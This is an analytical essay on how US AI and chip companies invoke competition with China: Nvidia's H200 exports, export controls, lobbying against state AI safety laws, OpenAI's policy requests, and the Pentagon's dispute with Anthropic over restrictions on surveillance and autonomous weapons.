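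In December 2025, President Trump said that he would allow sales of the H200, a more powerful Hopper chip. The Commerce Department set out the terms in January, which Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists:

- Officials would review each application individually, where they had previously presumed a refusal.
- Shipments to China and Macau could not exceed half the quantity shipped to American customers for use at home.
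- The exports could not reduce the supply available to American buyers.
- Chinese buyers had to follow screening procedures, and a third party had to test the chips in the United States.

The testing made the chips more expensive to supply because they had to enter the United States before going to China, which triggered a 25 per cent import tariff. Nvidia says it could not pass any of this cost on to customers. At Nvidia's average margin, a chip that sells for 100 costs 25 to make. If the tariff applied to the full price, it would reduce what Nvidia keeps from 75 to 50. That is still a very good margin, so the tariff probably was not enough to deter Nvidia from selling the chips.

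Beijing was the bigger obstacle. Nvidia received its first H200 licences in February 2026 but had no revenue from them by late April. It then took a $0.4 billion charge for excess H200 stock and commitments. Because the Chinese government restricted H200 shipments, they made up less than 1 per cent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the following quarter. Nvidia still earned $7.9 billion from customers based in China and Hong Kong that quarter. Its accounts do not break down this figure, but it could include graphics cards, and servers that Chinese companies build for buyers elsewhere.

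Nvidia's sales to China then picked up, reaching $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips in the quarter to 25 October 2026. In November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping them and had left them out of its forecast. The Standard's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* reports that about 600,000 H200s were stuck in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports, although several big internet companies had each obtained about 10,000.

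Kress gave no reason for the halt, but several are plausible. China was turning most of the chips away. Washington had tightened its rules the day before. Jensen Huang, the chief executive who had pushed hardest for these sales, had resigned the previous week after scrutiny of his ties to a former executive of a company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Nvidia's board had just formed a committee on national security and export controls.

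Nvidia can afford to stop shipping Hopper chips to China. *Nvidia stops shipping Hopper AI chips to China despite US approval* (Mathur, 2026) puts the company's revenue for the October quarter at $115.8 billion, so the licensed sales to China were about 2 per cent of the total. The equivalent share was about 10 per cent in the quarter when the H20 restriction arrived. Nvidia's quarterly revenue grew by $19.6 billion between July and October 2026, almost as much as Chinese customers had paid it in the whole previous financial year.

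But Nvidia's current sales in China understate its stake there. Huang estimated in 2025 that China would be worth about $50 billion a year to the company if it could sell competitive products there. A company may lobby as hard for potential sales as for existing ones.

### Does America win by selling?

Huang argued that keeping American chip makers out of China would help their Chinese competitors. Chinese firms that can't buy from Nvidia will buy from Huawei and other domestic suppliers, giving those suppliers money and experience to improve. Chinese programmers will write for Huawei's software, and eventually the suppliers will sell abroad. If Nvidia can sell in China, the world's second-largest community of AI programmers will keep using an American system. Nvidia would profit from these sales, but that does not make the argument wrong.

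Supporters of the controls reply that China lacks chips most of all. More chips would let Chinese developers train better models, some of which would help the armed forces. They think it matters little who collects the revenue if the sale narrows America's lead in a technology with military uses. They also doubt that China would stay dependent on American chips, since Beijing has spent heavily on its own chip industry for years and would presumably continue however many chips Nvidia sold.

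Selling an H200 to a Chinese AI developer gives it more computing power this year, but also takes an order away from a Chinese chip maker that might otherwise have improved over several years. The added computing power is the greater concern if the decisive AI models are expected within two or three years, while Huang's argument carries more weight if the contest is expected to last decades.

Beijing's behaviour gives both sides some support. It restricted H200 imports to reduce dependence on American technology, even though its own companies needed more computing power. That suggests Chinese officials agree with Huang about how Nvidia's chips would affect domestic suppliers. It also means his policy may not work, because the Chinese government will not let its companies become as dependent as his argument requires. Nvidia's defenders can answer that Beijing became this wary only after years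 of American controls. And China may have found the chips easier to refuse because its companies could rent better ones in Southeast Asia.

The 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong are about 800 times the threshold at which the November rule requires a licence for a data centre serving Chinese customers.

Nvidia's case prevailed in Washington for a time. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department's under secretary for industry and security, defended the H200 policy by arguing that controlled sales would strengthen the American technology ecosystem, much as Huang had argued. The Business Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* connects the decision to Huang's strong personal relationship with Trump. The old critics of the arms trade would have found such access to a president familiar, but Nvidia used it to argue for trade with China, the United States' rival.

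The effect of the lobbying is as hard to establish as it was for the munitions companies in 1933. Trump had his own reasons to keep relations with China calm. According to ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026), he suggested that his commerce secretary may have delayed restrictions on one of Nvidia's customers to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing. The administration also never agreed to Nvidia's request to sell its more advanced Blackwell chips to China.

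### Developers that stay out of China

Several American AI developers have little to lose in China. OpenAI blocked access to its API from China in July 2024, and Anthropic has never offered Claude there. Chinese companies could still use Claude through subsidiaries in places such as Singapore. In September 2025 Anthropic therefore barred any organisation more than 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in countries it does not serve, wherever that organisation operates.

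Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in February 2026 that the company had given up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. The figure is the company's own, and Amodei did not say what period it covered. If it was $300 million a year, it would have been 6.5 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, but less than half a per cent of its revenue at the pace of late 2026. It would also be more than the $200 million that the Pentagon could have paid Anthropic under its 2025 agreement, so a firm that cared only about this year's income would have kept the Chinese customers and given up the Pentagon agreement.

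The bar also had a commercial reason. In its announcement, Anthropic warned that Chinese-controlled companies could use Claude to improve their own models and then compete with American firms. One way to do this is distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers, Moonshot and MiniMax, of doing this through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Chinese customers are mainly a source of revenue for a chip maker, whereas an AI developer's Chinese customers may be competitors studying its product.

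Export controls on chips divide the two kinds of firm even more sharply. Anthropic has consistently supported strict controls. In April 2025 it asked the government to let countries in the middle tier of a planned licensing system buy fewer chips without a licence, so it wanted tighter limits on many neutral states as well as on China. It said smugglers had hidden chips in fake baby bumps and packed them alongside live lobsters, and Nvidia publicly accused it of telling tall tales. In January 2026 Amodei compared selling H200s to China to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea.

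Amodei has consistently given security as his reason, but the controls could also help Anthropic against its Chinese competitors. A developer with fewer chips can run fewer experiments, must train smaller models or take longer, and has less computing power left to serve customers. It therefore has less to offer a bank in Brazil choosing between its model and an American one. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that the chip embargo was his company's problem and that money had never been.

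The controls may also leave more chips for American buyers. In 2025 Microsoft backed a bill that would have made chip makers offer scarce processors to American customers before Chinese ones, and Nvidia opposed it. A company that buys chips has an interest in keeping other buyers out, even if it has no concern about China's military.

This benefit is smaller if chips get past the controls. Singh reports that Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claimed DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and the payments group Ant had developed their latest models on Blackwell chips, which the United States does not allow Nvidia to sell to China. DePue made the claim in a social media post, so it needs some caution. If he is right, the controls have made computing more expensive and less certain for Chinese developers without cutting off their access.

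Anthropic's support for controls does not reveal Amodei's motives, because he could favor the same policy out of sincere fear or for commercial advantage. The revenue Anthropic gave up is somewhat better evidence of sincerity, but it was a small share of a fast-growing business. Anthropic would lose very few sales if Washington and Beijing cut technology trade further, whereas Nvidia had far more to lose when it was selling billions of dollars of H20s each quarter.

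### Exporting American AI

In July 2025, Trump ordered the Commerce Department to create a programme for exporting American AI. The programme invites groups of companies to propose complete packages of chips, data centres, models and applications for foreign buyers, and the government can help with loans, guarantees and diplomacy. One stated aim is to reduce other countries' dependence on AI from America's adversaries. Such packages suit nearly everyone in the industry, because the chip maker, the cloud provider and the developer all get a sale.

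OpenAI had started its own programme, *OpenAI for Countries*, two months earlier. The company offers to help governments build data centres and adapt its products to local needs, and it presents this as a democratic alternative to authoritarian AI. The first project is in the United Arab Emirates, which has close ties to Washington but also trades heavily with China. Fear of the rival is most useful to an American seller with buyers like this, because Washington would have less reason to help pay for the sale if the customer could only buy American.

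These programmes give companies a reason to keep mentioning China, but the risk that a customer might buy Chinese is enough for that. An actual break between the United States and China could force neutral customers to choose sides, and some might choose China. The programmes also conflict with the export controls. Malaysia and Brazil are natural markets for American AI packages, and both are among the five countries that now need licences for the chips. A company selling there wants Washington to worry enough about Chinese competition to support the sale, but not so much about smuggling that it blocks the sale.

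### China's open models

Chinese developers have found a different way into foreign markets. DeepSeek, Alibaba and several others publish the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of many of their models. Anyone with suitable hardware can download and run these models without sending data to China, which removes one of the main objections foreign customers have to a Chinese supplier.

Giving models away also suits developers that are short of chips. When an Indonesian firm runs a Chinese model on its own computers, the developer doesn't have to supply any computing power. It often earns nothing from that use, but it hopes to make money elsewhere, for instance from cloud services or a more convenient paid version. It also gains programmers who know its models and build on them. Like Nvidia, the developer is trying to make its product a standard, but its main product is free.

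By one measure it has worked well. Researchers at MIT and Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models, found in 2025 that Chinese models made up about 17 per cent of downloads over the previous year, slightly more than American ones. Downloads are only a rough guide to use, because one company may download a model many times and another may serve millions of people from a single copy. They also leave out closed models such as Claude, which earn American developers most of their money.

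Nvidia told investors that open models encourage use of its products worldwide, whoever trained them, but that demand for its chips could fall if people mainly run the models on competitors' hardware. When a customer in São Paulo runs a Chinese model on Nvidia chips, Nvidia gains business and OpenAI loses a sale. If the same model runs best on Huawei's chips, both American companies lose business.

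Tension with the United States also both helps and hurts Chinese developers. It shields them at home from American competitors, several of which have chosen to stay out of China, but it threatens the openness that their strategy relies on abroad. Singh relays a Nikkei Asia report in which a source at a leading Chinese laboratory said developers there fear that Washington will restrict or ban Chinese open models. A ban could not recall copies that people have already downloaded, but it could stop American companies from using them and make firms in allied countries hesitate to do so.

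## Race rhetoric and the fight over domestic regulation

An AI company can win lighter regulation by talking about a race with China, even if relations with China never change. It only needs enough legislators to worry that a bill would help Beijing, not new customers or a bigger defence budget. Critics therefore often say that race rhetoric is mainly a way to avoid regulation. The companies' lobbying partly supports this claim. But some companies also cite China when asking for power lines, government contracts and bans on Chinese competitors, and some have asked for more regulation.

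### How a safety rule becomes a national danger

Suppose a state proposes that developers must test powerful models for dangerous abilities before releasing them. The argument against the rule has three steps:

1. Testing takes time, money and staff, so it slows American firms down.
2. Chinese firms don't have to follow the rule, so they catch up or move ahead.
3. The country with the best AI will have the stronger economy and armed forces, so the rule endangers the nation.

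Without the third step, legislators would weigh the cost to companies against the harm that testing might prevent. The third step makes the possible loss so large that even a short delay looks reckless. It also makes the purpose of the rule irrelevant, so a company can use the same argument against a privacy law, a competition lawsuit or a copyright claim.

The second step assumes that Chinese firms face fewer rules, which is doubtful. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025), China has had binding rules on generative AI since July 2023, including security assessments before a model's public release. Baidu held back its chatbot, ERNIE Bot, for about six months while officials completed the assessment. The regulation therefore delays Chinese products, though much of it is about political content and so is no substitute for testing whether a model could help someone build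 a weapon.

### From Facebook to the super PACs

Mark Zuckerberg made an early version of the argument in 2018, when the US Senate questioned him about Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts his warning that American companies would fall behind Chinese ones if the US restricted innovation in areas such as facial recognition. Abiri also quotes his prepared notes, which contained the argument that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies.

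The argument was common by the time the Senate held its Oversight of AI hearings in 2023 and 2024. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of the hearings, found that industry witnesses often invoked competition and hostility between countries. They also linked unrestricted AI development to American values, and several senators then did the same. That order is consistent with the companies persuading the senators, but some politicians were already worried about China. Chuck Schumer, then Senate majority leader, warned in a June 2023 speech that the Chinese Communist Party could leap ahead and set the rules for AI.

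In 2024 the argument became part of a public campaign against California's SB 1047. The bill would have required developers to test their most powerful models for safety before release, which no American bill had proposed before. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI companies, paid for a website urging Californians to contact their representatives and warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The legislature passed the bill anyway, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. His stated reason was that the bill selected models by size and cost, whether or not anyone used them in risky settings, not that it would help China.

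In 2025, opponents of AI regulation invoked the race with China against federal rules and then against AI laws in every state. On 20 January, his first day back in office, President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI. DeepSeek released its R1 model the same day. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said R1 showed that Trump was right to revoke the order, which he said had hamstrung American companies without regard to whether China would do the same. In May, Senator Ted Cruz held a hearing called "Winning the AI Race", and the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have suspended state AI laws for ten years. Supporters warned that America would lose to China without the suspension. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the suspension from the bill.

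The vote is strong evidence that race rhetoric does not automatically get companies what they want. Many Republicans who wanted to beat China also wanted their own states to be able to protect children or musicians from AI. Trump tried again in December with an executive order against state AI laws. But a president can't cancel a state law by order, and OpenAI had acknowledged earlier that year that overriding state laws would take an act of Congress.

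The industry's supporters also took the argument to voters. In 2025 the American Edge Project, an advocacy group that Meta funds, ran Facebook and television advertisements about an AI race with China. Its chief executive said that a patchwork of state laws would give China a chance to surge ahead. That August, Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched Leading the Future, a super PAC (an American political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates). It raised more than $100 million, according to Transformer, and promised to oppose policies that would help China gain superiority in AI. Meta launched two more super PACs to influence state politics. Campaigners also paid social-media influencers to spread the message in 2025 and 2026.

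The super PAC's budget gives a rough idea of what lighter regulation is worth to its donors. They contributed more than $100 million for only a chance of friendlier laws, while OpenAI's 2025 agreement with the Pentagon was worth at most $200 million. The sum shows that regulation matters a good deal to them, but not whether it matters more than defence work, because many of them invest in several AI companies.

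### What OpenAI asked for in March 2025

In early 2025 the White House invited suggestions for a national AI plan. Just Security lists Google, Anthropic, several think tanks and a news publishers' association among those who replied. Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan* described this as a rare chance for technology companies to hand Trump a wish list, and said they were using DeepSeek's success to push for controversial policies.

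OpenAI's submission (2025) is good evidence of what a developer wants when it talks about China, because it sets out the company's requests in detail. It names four strategic advantages for China. Two are the Chinese government's ability to marshal money, energy and talent, and the Belt and Road programme, through which China builds infrastructure abroad. The other two are restrictions on American companies: US state AI laws, which OpenAI says are easier to enforce against American firms than Chinese ones, and copyright rules that could limit the data available for training.

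OpenAI made 40 requests, counting each bulleted or separately headed proposal once. It used China to justify all five groups of them.

| Kind of request | Number | What OpenAI asked the government to do | How OpenAI brought in China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lighter rules | 6 | Shield developers from state laws and liability; test models with willing firms; compare American and foreign models; coordinate standards; share threat intelligence; reward firms that take part | State laws burden American firms more than Chinese ones |
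| Copyright | 4 | Resist foreign copyright rules; check whether other countries restrict data; open up government data; weigh in on lawsuits and policy debates | Chinese developers will use copyrighted work anyway |
| Infrastructure | 10 | Create an investment fund; guarantee purchases of computing; offer tax credits and loans; expand power lines; digitise government records; form a compact with allies; set up zones with faster permits; train workers; create university AI laboratories; give data centres priority for electrical equipment | Investment will otherwise flow to projects backed by China |
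| Export policy | 14 | Ease capital flows; coordinate bans on Chinese AI infrastructure; represent American firms in standards bodies; end limits on chips for trusted countries; keep licence exceptions; set four security conditions for data centres there; take four steps to help riskier countries qualify; allow exports to secure buyers in those countries | American AI should spread through the world while China is kept from the best chips |
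| Government purchases | 6 | Approve cloud software faster; allow tests with real data; speed up purchasing; commission custom models for national security; fund the computing for them; issue security clearances sooner | China has ambitious targets for using AI in government and the military |

The six requests for lighter rules make up 15 per cent of the 40 in total. Only one is for relief from state laws, and most of the others describe the voluntary cooperation that OpenAI offered in return. But elsewhere in the submission, OpenAI also asked for faster permits for power lines, fewer limits on chip exports and quicker security approval for government software, all of which would relax or speed up a legal requirement. If these are included, about 14 of the 40 requests, or 35 per cent, concern regulation. Some of these classifications are debatable, but even on this generous count, most of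 the requests concern something other than regulation.

China also plays a small part in most of the individual requests. Transformer reports that OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and invoked it in every policy proposal. Each group of requests does invoke China, but only four of the 40 requests name China or a Chinese company in their own text. Two would ban Chinese equipment, one concerns Chinese espionage, and one proposes an alliance to compete with Chinese infrastructure projects. Most of the others would make sense in a letter about jobs or economic growth. For example, OpenAI would benefit from faster approval of government software even if China had no AI industry.

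Counting requests does not show how much each is worth. OpenAI put relief from state laws first, citing 781 AI bills that state legislators had already introduced that year. It made its most dramatic claim about copyright, saying the race would be "effectively over" if Chinese developers could train on everything and American ones could not. A lot of money depends on copyright. In September 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a case with authors, about a third of its revenue that year and more than seven times the maximum value of its Pentagon agreement. That case concerned pirated copies of books, so a rule allowing developers to train on copyrighted work might not have prevented this cost. The settlement still shows that legal costs can be far larger than a developer's income from the military.

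### How common the argument is

Race rhetoric is one of several arguments against regulation, and the best available count suggests it is not the most common. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of corporate influence in 100 news articles in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*.

The researchers defined 27 techniques of influence, from lobbying to hiring former officials. They took 75 of the articles from Reuters coverage around the global AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France and the negotiations over the European Union's AI Act. The other 25 came from a collection they had already gathered on the subject. Two people labelled each article separately, then settled their differences by discussion.

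The researchers found 249 instances of the techniques. Almost half of the articles also contained an argument they considered a justification for corporate influence. The claim that regulation stifles innovation appeared in 16 articles and complaints about red tape in 15. National interest, which includes warnings about falling behind or losing the AI race, came third. The text doesn't give its exact count, but it must be between 12 and 15, because the fourth argument, competitiveness, appeared in 12.

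These numbers should be read with some caution. The two readers chose exactly the same techniques for only 21 articles and had no technique in common for 35, so other readers might have produced a different total. The hand-picked articles also raise the overall figures. Lobbying, for example, appeared in 40 per cent of them but only 3 per cent of the Reuters articles. The researchers also count complaints about red tape as a justification for corporate influence, although some rules are needlessly burdensome.

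The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight* compares the companies' methods to those of the tobacco, drug and oil industries. The comparison of methods is fair, but Birhane and colleagues did not try to measure whether those methods changed any law. The articles they studied end in March 2025, before the fight over suspending state laws and the launch of Leading the Future, so race rhetoric may have become more common since.

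Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Shakeel Hashim, Coleman Snell and a fourth co-author trace how the technology industry used the story of an AI race to promote export controls, military partnerships and lighter regulation. The fourth co-author summarised the work in Transformer, which Hashim edits, and described the paper as forthcoming. By October 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) had cited *When the Chips Are Down* by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Liu, Snell and Hashim. This is probably the same paper. If so, it was at least in circulation by then, though the citation does not show whether a journal had reviewed it.

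Ó hÉigeartaigh had already written in a separate paper that the story of China racing to superintelligence was "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the AI industry, similarly wrote that the story's loudest supporters came mostly from technology companies and the US defence establishment.

There is fairly good evidence that the story exaggerates China's intentions. China's main plan for AI concentrates on getting existing AI into factories, services and other industries, and doesn't mention artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. The latest five-year plan says only that China will explore ways to develop general AI, and the government has not gathered the country's computing power for a single national effort. But the heads of DeepSeek,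 Alibaba and Zhipu say they want to build AGI, and Abiri quotes President Xi Jinping calling AI a strategic technology. China is plainly competing in AI, but there is much less evidence that its government is rushing to build superintelligence.

The campaigns against state laws mostly relied on the weaker claim, that regulation would help Chinese competitors, which can be argued without showing that Beijing wants superintelligence. Threat inflation is easier to see in the stronger claim, that the first country to build superintelligence will dominate the world permanently. Companies and officials have used that claim more often to argue for export controls and huge data centres.

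Transformer also discloses that its main funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), has close links with Anthropic. The people studying race rhetoric are not neutral about AI regulation, but this doesn't make the research wrong, and the article criticizes Anthropic too.

### Would regulation really lose the race?

Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, accepts for the sake of argument that America and China are in a race, and asks whether dropping safety rules would help either country win. He calls this policy the Regulation Sacrifice. Its supporters want their country to win first and deal with the risks afterwards. He argues that this makes sense only if a lead will last, regulation slows companies enough to matter, and the security gained from getting ahead outweighs the new dangers.

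Abiri disputes the claim that a lead in AI will last, arguing that advantages disappear within months. On Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' answers, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3 per cent in January 2024 to 1.7 per cent in February 2025. Yet America had about ten times as much AI computing power and attracted $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024, against China's $9.3 billion. Developers publish many of their models, researchers change jobs, and each level of ability quickly becomes cheaper to reach.

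Supporters of the race can reasonably reply that people's preferences between chatbots are a narrow measure, and that a country with ten times the computing power can run many more copies of an equally good model. A short lead could also be enough if AI systems start to speed up AI research, because the leader would then improve faster than its rivals. But neither point is a strong reason to drop safety rules. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* also puts America's advantage in computing power at about ten to one, and says it is growing. If the lead depends mostly on chips and data centres, requiring developers to test models would leave most of it intact.

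Abiri disputes the claim that regulation slows companies enough to matter. He argues that well-designed rules often speed companies up, because they know what regulators expect. He cites a British scheme, under which financial firms can test products under supervision, that cut their approval times by 40 per cent. He also cites the median review time for a new drug in the United States, which fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9 after Congress reformed the process.

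This is the weakest part of Abiri's case. Both examples compare slow regulation with faster regulation, not with no regulation. His evidence specific to AI is a survey about investment in digital assets, a different industry. His own example of ERNIE Bot shows that an approval process can delay a product by half a year. He also concedes that badly designed rules can be very costly, citing American banking reforms that added more than $50 billion a year to banks' costs.

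A better reply is that some delays stay fixed while others grow. If testing adds one month before each release but the developer keeps training its next model in the meantime, the developer stays one month behind where it would otherwise have been, no matter how many models it releases. A rule that slowed all its research by 5 per cent would be worse, because the delay would grow to three months after five years. Most safety bills are closer to the first case. A company that says a bill would lose the race should have to show that the bill is closer to the second.

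Abiri doubts that getting ahead in AI makes a country safer overall, because he thinks faster, less regulated development creates dangers of its own. He worries about cyberattacks and misinformation in the near term, biological weapons later, and eventually AI that nobody can control. If a country wins the race by releasing unsafe models, its enemies may be able to use those models against it.

Supporters of the race can reply that these dangers will arrive anyway. A California law does not bind a Chinese developer, so if a Chinese model can help attackers, America will want better AI to defend itself. This is a serious argument about foreign models, but it is much less convincing about American ones. Criminals can misuse those and spies can steal them, so testing them before release is useful whatever China does.

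The Regulation Sacrifice argument depends on all three assumptions, and for an ordinary testing rule the second looks doubtful and the third more so. This doesn't show that the people making the argument are insincere. Plenty of officials with no shares in AI companies believe it.

### Is avoiding regulation the main motive?

The claim fits Meta and Andreessen Horowitz best, because both repeatedly made or paid for the argument when particular laws were under discussion. In 2016, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg jogged around Tiananmen Square to try to win over the Chinese government. Two years later, with Congress considering new rules, he warned senators about Chinese competitors. His hopes of bringing Facebook to China had also faded by then, so the threat of regulation may not be the only reason for the change. Andreessen Horowitz co-founder Marc Andreessen called Chinese dominance the greatest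 risk from AI in an essay against safety regulation. He may well believe it, but he was also defending his investments.

OpenAI was using the race argument before anyone was seriously trying to regulate the company. In 2017, according to a New Yorker report cited by Transformer, Sam Altman told US intelligence officials that China had launched a huge AGI project and that OpenAI needed billions in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch". Altman was seeking funding rather than lighter regulation. AI Now Institute describes such patronage, from the US government and perhaps from others, as the broader benefit of race rhetoric to American companies.

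OpenAI (2025) made this case again in another submission that October, saying that keeping America's lead depended on chips, data, talent and energy. It also welcomed an Energy Department effort to simplify the separate state procedures that slow new power supplies, so its case for infrastructure is partly about regulation. A developer that needs electricity for a data centre may care more about a permit for a power line than about any law on AI safety.

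Government contracts and protection from Chinese competitors are further motives. Contracts most obviously benefit defence-technology firms such as Palantir, but OpenAI also asked the government to pay for custom national-security models that have no commercial market. OpenAI wanted trusted countries to ban Huawei chips from their data centres, along with Chinese models that create privacy or security risks. It warned that Beijing could force DeepSeek to manipulate its models. The danger may be real, but a ban would also remove one of OpenAI's competitors.

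Sincere belief is the hardest explanation to test, because a sincere executive and a cynical one can say the same thing. Cases where acting on the belief hurts the company are better evidence. Anthropic gave up too little Chinese revenue to settle the question. Its position on domestic regulation is more useful, because a company that talked about China mainly to avoid rules would not ask to be regulated.

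Anthropic has used race rhetoric in domestic policy debates too. Dario Amodei told Congress in 2023 that pausing American AI development would only hand its power to adversaries. In its own March 2025 submission, Anthropic warned that American developers might move abroad if they couldn't get enough energy. The company invokes China to argue against a pause and for more energy, but it has supported several rules that Meta and Andreessen Horowitz opposed.

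### When developers ask for rules

Anthropic said in 2024 that the benefits of an amended SB 1047 probably outweighed its drawbacks. The following year it endorsed another California bill, SB 53. That bill became law and requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. In 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million, a fifth of what Leading the Future raised, to a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. The donation is hard to explain if Anthropic's main aim is to avoid regulation.

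OpenAI's position has changed more. It opposed SB 1047, saying that such rules should come from the federal government. In March 2025 it proposed that developers work with the government "on a purely voluntary and optional basis". By September 2026 it was calling for mandatory national safety rules. Both companies have also backed California's SB 813. The bill's original 2025 version would have let state-approved private bodies certify AI models and given the developers of those models some protection in lawsuits over harm.

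Critics can reply that large companies often like regulation they helped to write. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) cites the economist George Stigler, who argued that industries usually acquire the regulation that governs them and shape it for their own benefit. Industries have more money than the general public and care more about the details. AI companies also know far more about the technology than the officials who regulate it.

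Large firms can afford compliance more easily too. If a rule had required every developer to spend $20 million on testing and paperwork in 2025, that would have been 0.4 per cent of Anthropic's revenue for the year, but half the revenue of a start-up earning $40 million. The rule would cost the large company money but also remove a competitor.

Anthropic's support for SB 53 probably had more to do with how little the law required it to change than with a wish to hurt small start-ups. SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for developers with revenue above $500 million, and SB 1047 covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, so neither would have crushed a small start-up. Anthropic already published a safety policy before SB 53 required one, so the law mainly made its competitors do the same. Anthropic could have sincerely wanted the law and also gained from it.

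Protection from lawsuits is a more obvious commercial reason to support SB 813. A developer might pay for certification if it made a very expensive court case less likely. Whether the public would benefit depends on how strict the certifiers are and whether developers can choose the most lenient one.

A national rule can also free developers from state ones. A developer facing several state laws may have to test the same model several times, report to several regulators and defend itself in several courts, so it could prefer a single federal rule, even a fairly demanding one. Here too it can invoke competition with China, arguing that the patchwork of state laws weakens the United States while still asking for regulation.

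But if critics count both opposition to rules and support for them as proof of self-interest, no company could show its sincerity. They need to look at which rules it supports. Support is better evidence of sincerity when a rule would force the company to do something new, let regulators punish it for failing, and give it no protection from lawsuits in return. Anthropic's support for SB 1047 meets these conditions better than either company's support for SB 813.

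A company's position on what should happen to state laws before Congress acts is also evidence of why it cites competition with China. OpenAI's 2025 proposal would have overridden state safety laws in return for voluntary cooperation, leaving developers with no binding state or federal safety rule. Amodei publicly opposed the ten-year suspension because it would have stopped states from acting but set no national standard. A company that accepts state laws until Congress passes a mandatory rule is not citing China mainly to escape regulation, but one that wants the state laws gone first may be, even if it also asks for a national rule.

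## What governments can give and take away

An AI developer that earns almost nothing from the military can still depend heavily on its government. Before it can sell to customers such as law firms, it needs a data centre, which requires planning permission, a connection to the power grid and often water for cooling. The developer also needs chips, lenders who will wait years for repayment, and legal permission to sell its model. Governments can ease or block all of these.

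OpenAI's 2025 submission asked for government help through faster permits, tax credits and loans. Governments can also hurt a developer without passing a law against AI, simply by being slow. In an invented example, a developer must pay 1,000 a year for a data centre and expects to earn 1,500 a year from it. If approval for the power line comes six months late, the developer earns only 750 in the first year but still owes 1,000, so an expected profit of 500 becomes a loss of 250.

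Anthropic has warned investors that many of its infrastructure costs are fixed, while its revenue depends largely on how much customers use its models, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. It also warned that changing attitudes to data centres could affect its access to electricity and water.

A government can withdraw permission to sell much faster than it can build a power line. *US Federal Government And Anthropic* (Harris and Cho) reports that the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, on 12 June 2026 and lifted them on 30 June. Export controls normally concern foreign buyers, but Anthropic disabled both models for every customer to make sure it complied, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

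Anthropic's revenue that quarter, calculated from its 45 per cent growth in the next, was about $11.6 billion, or $127 million a day. Losing all of it for 18 days would have cost about $2.3 billion. The real loss was probably much smaller, because customers could use other Claude models, but even a tenth of that sum is more than the $200 million maximum of Anthropic's Pentagon agreement.

### The two uses Anthropic refused

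Before it fell out with Anthropic, the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, had been using Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national-security work, since March 2025. The rules for Claude Gov were looser than those for civilian customers and allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. They always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without human control. Both sides accept these facts, which are set out in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

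In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil, its platform for AI tools, and told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Dario Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could be grave, and that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. A better model could resolve his objection about weapons, but resolving the one about surveillance would require a change in the law.

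The Pentagon held that a supplier should not decide what soldiers may lawfully do. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026, called Anthropic's concerns understandable, and said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over his department. Commanders have good reason to avoid discovering during an operation that the software's maker disapproves. Anthropic replied that it had never objected to a particular military operation.

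Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label the government normally uses for suppliers with ties to foreign adversaries, and cut it off from the Pentagon and its partners. Or he might obtain Claude without the restrictions by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence requires. These threats contradict each other, since the first implies that Claude is too dangerous to use and the second that it is essential.

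Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the designation and forbade defence contractors to do any business with the company, even non-military business. He made a formal determination on 3 March. The Pentagon then cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and began removing Claude from its systems, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

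### What Anthropic stood to lose

Anthropic sued on 9 March, and its executives gave the courts estimates of how much business it might lose. The Standard reports these estimates, some of which are in annual recurring revenue, the amount that continuing contracts bring in over a year.

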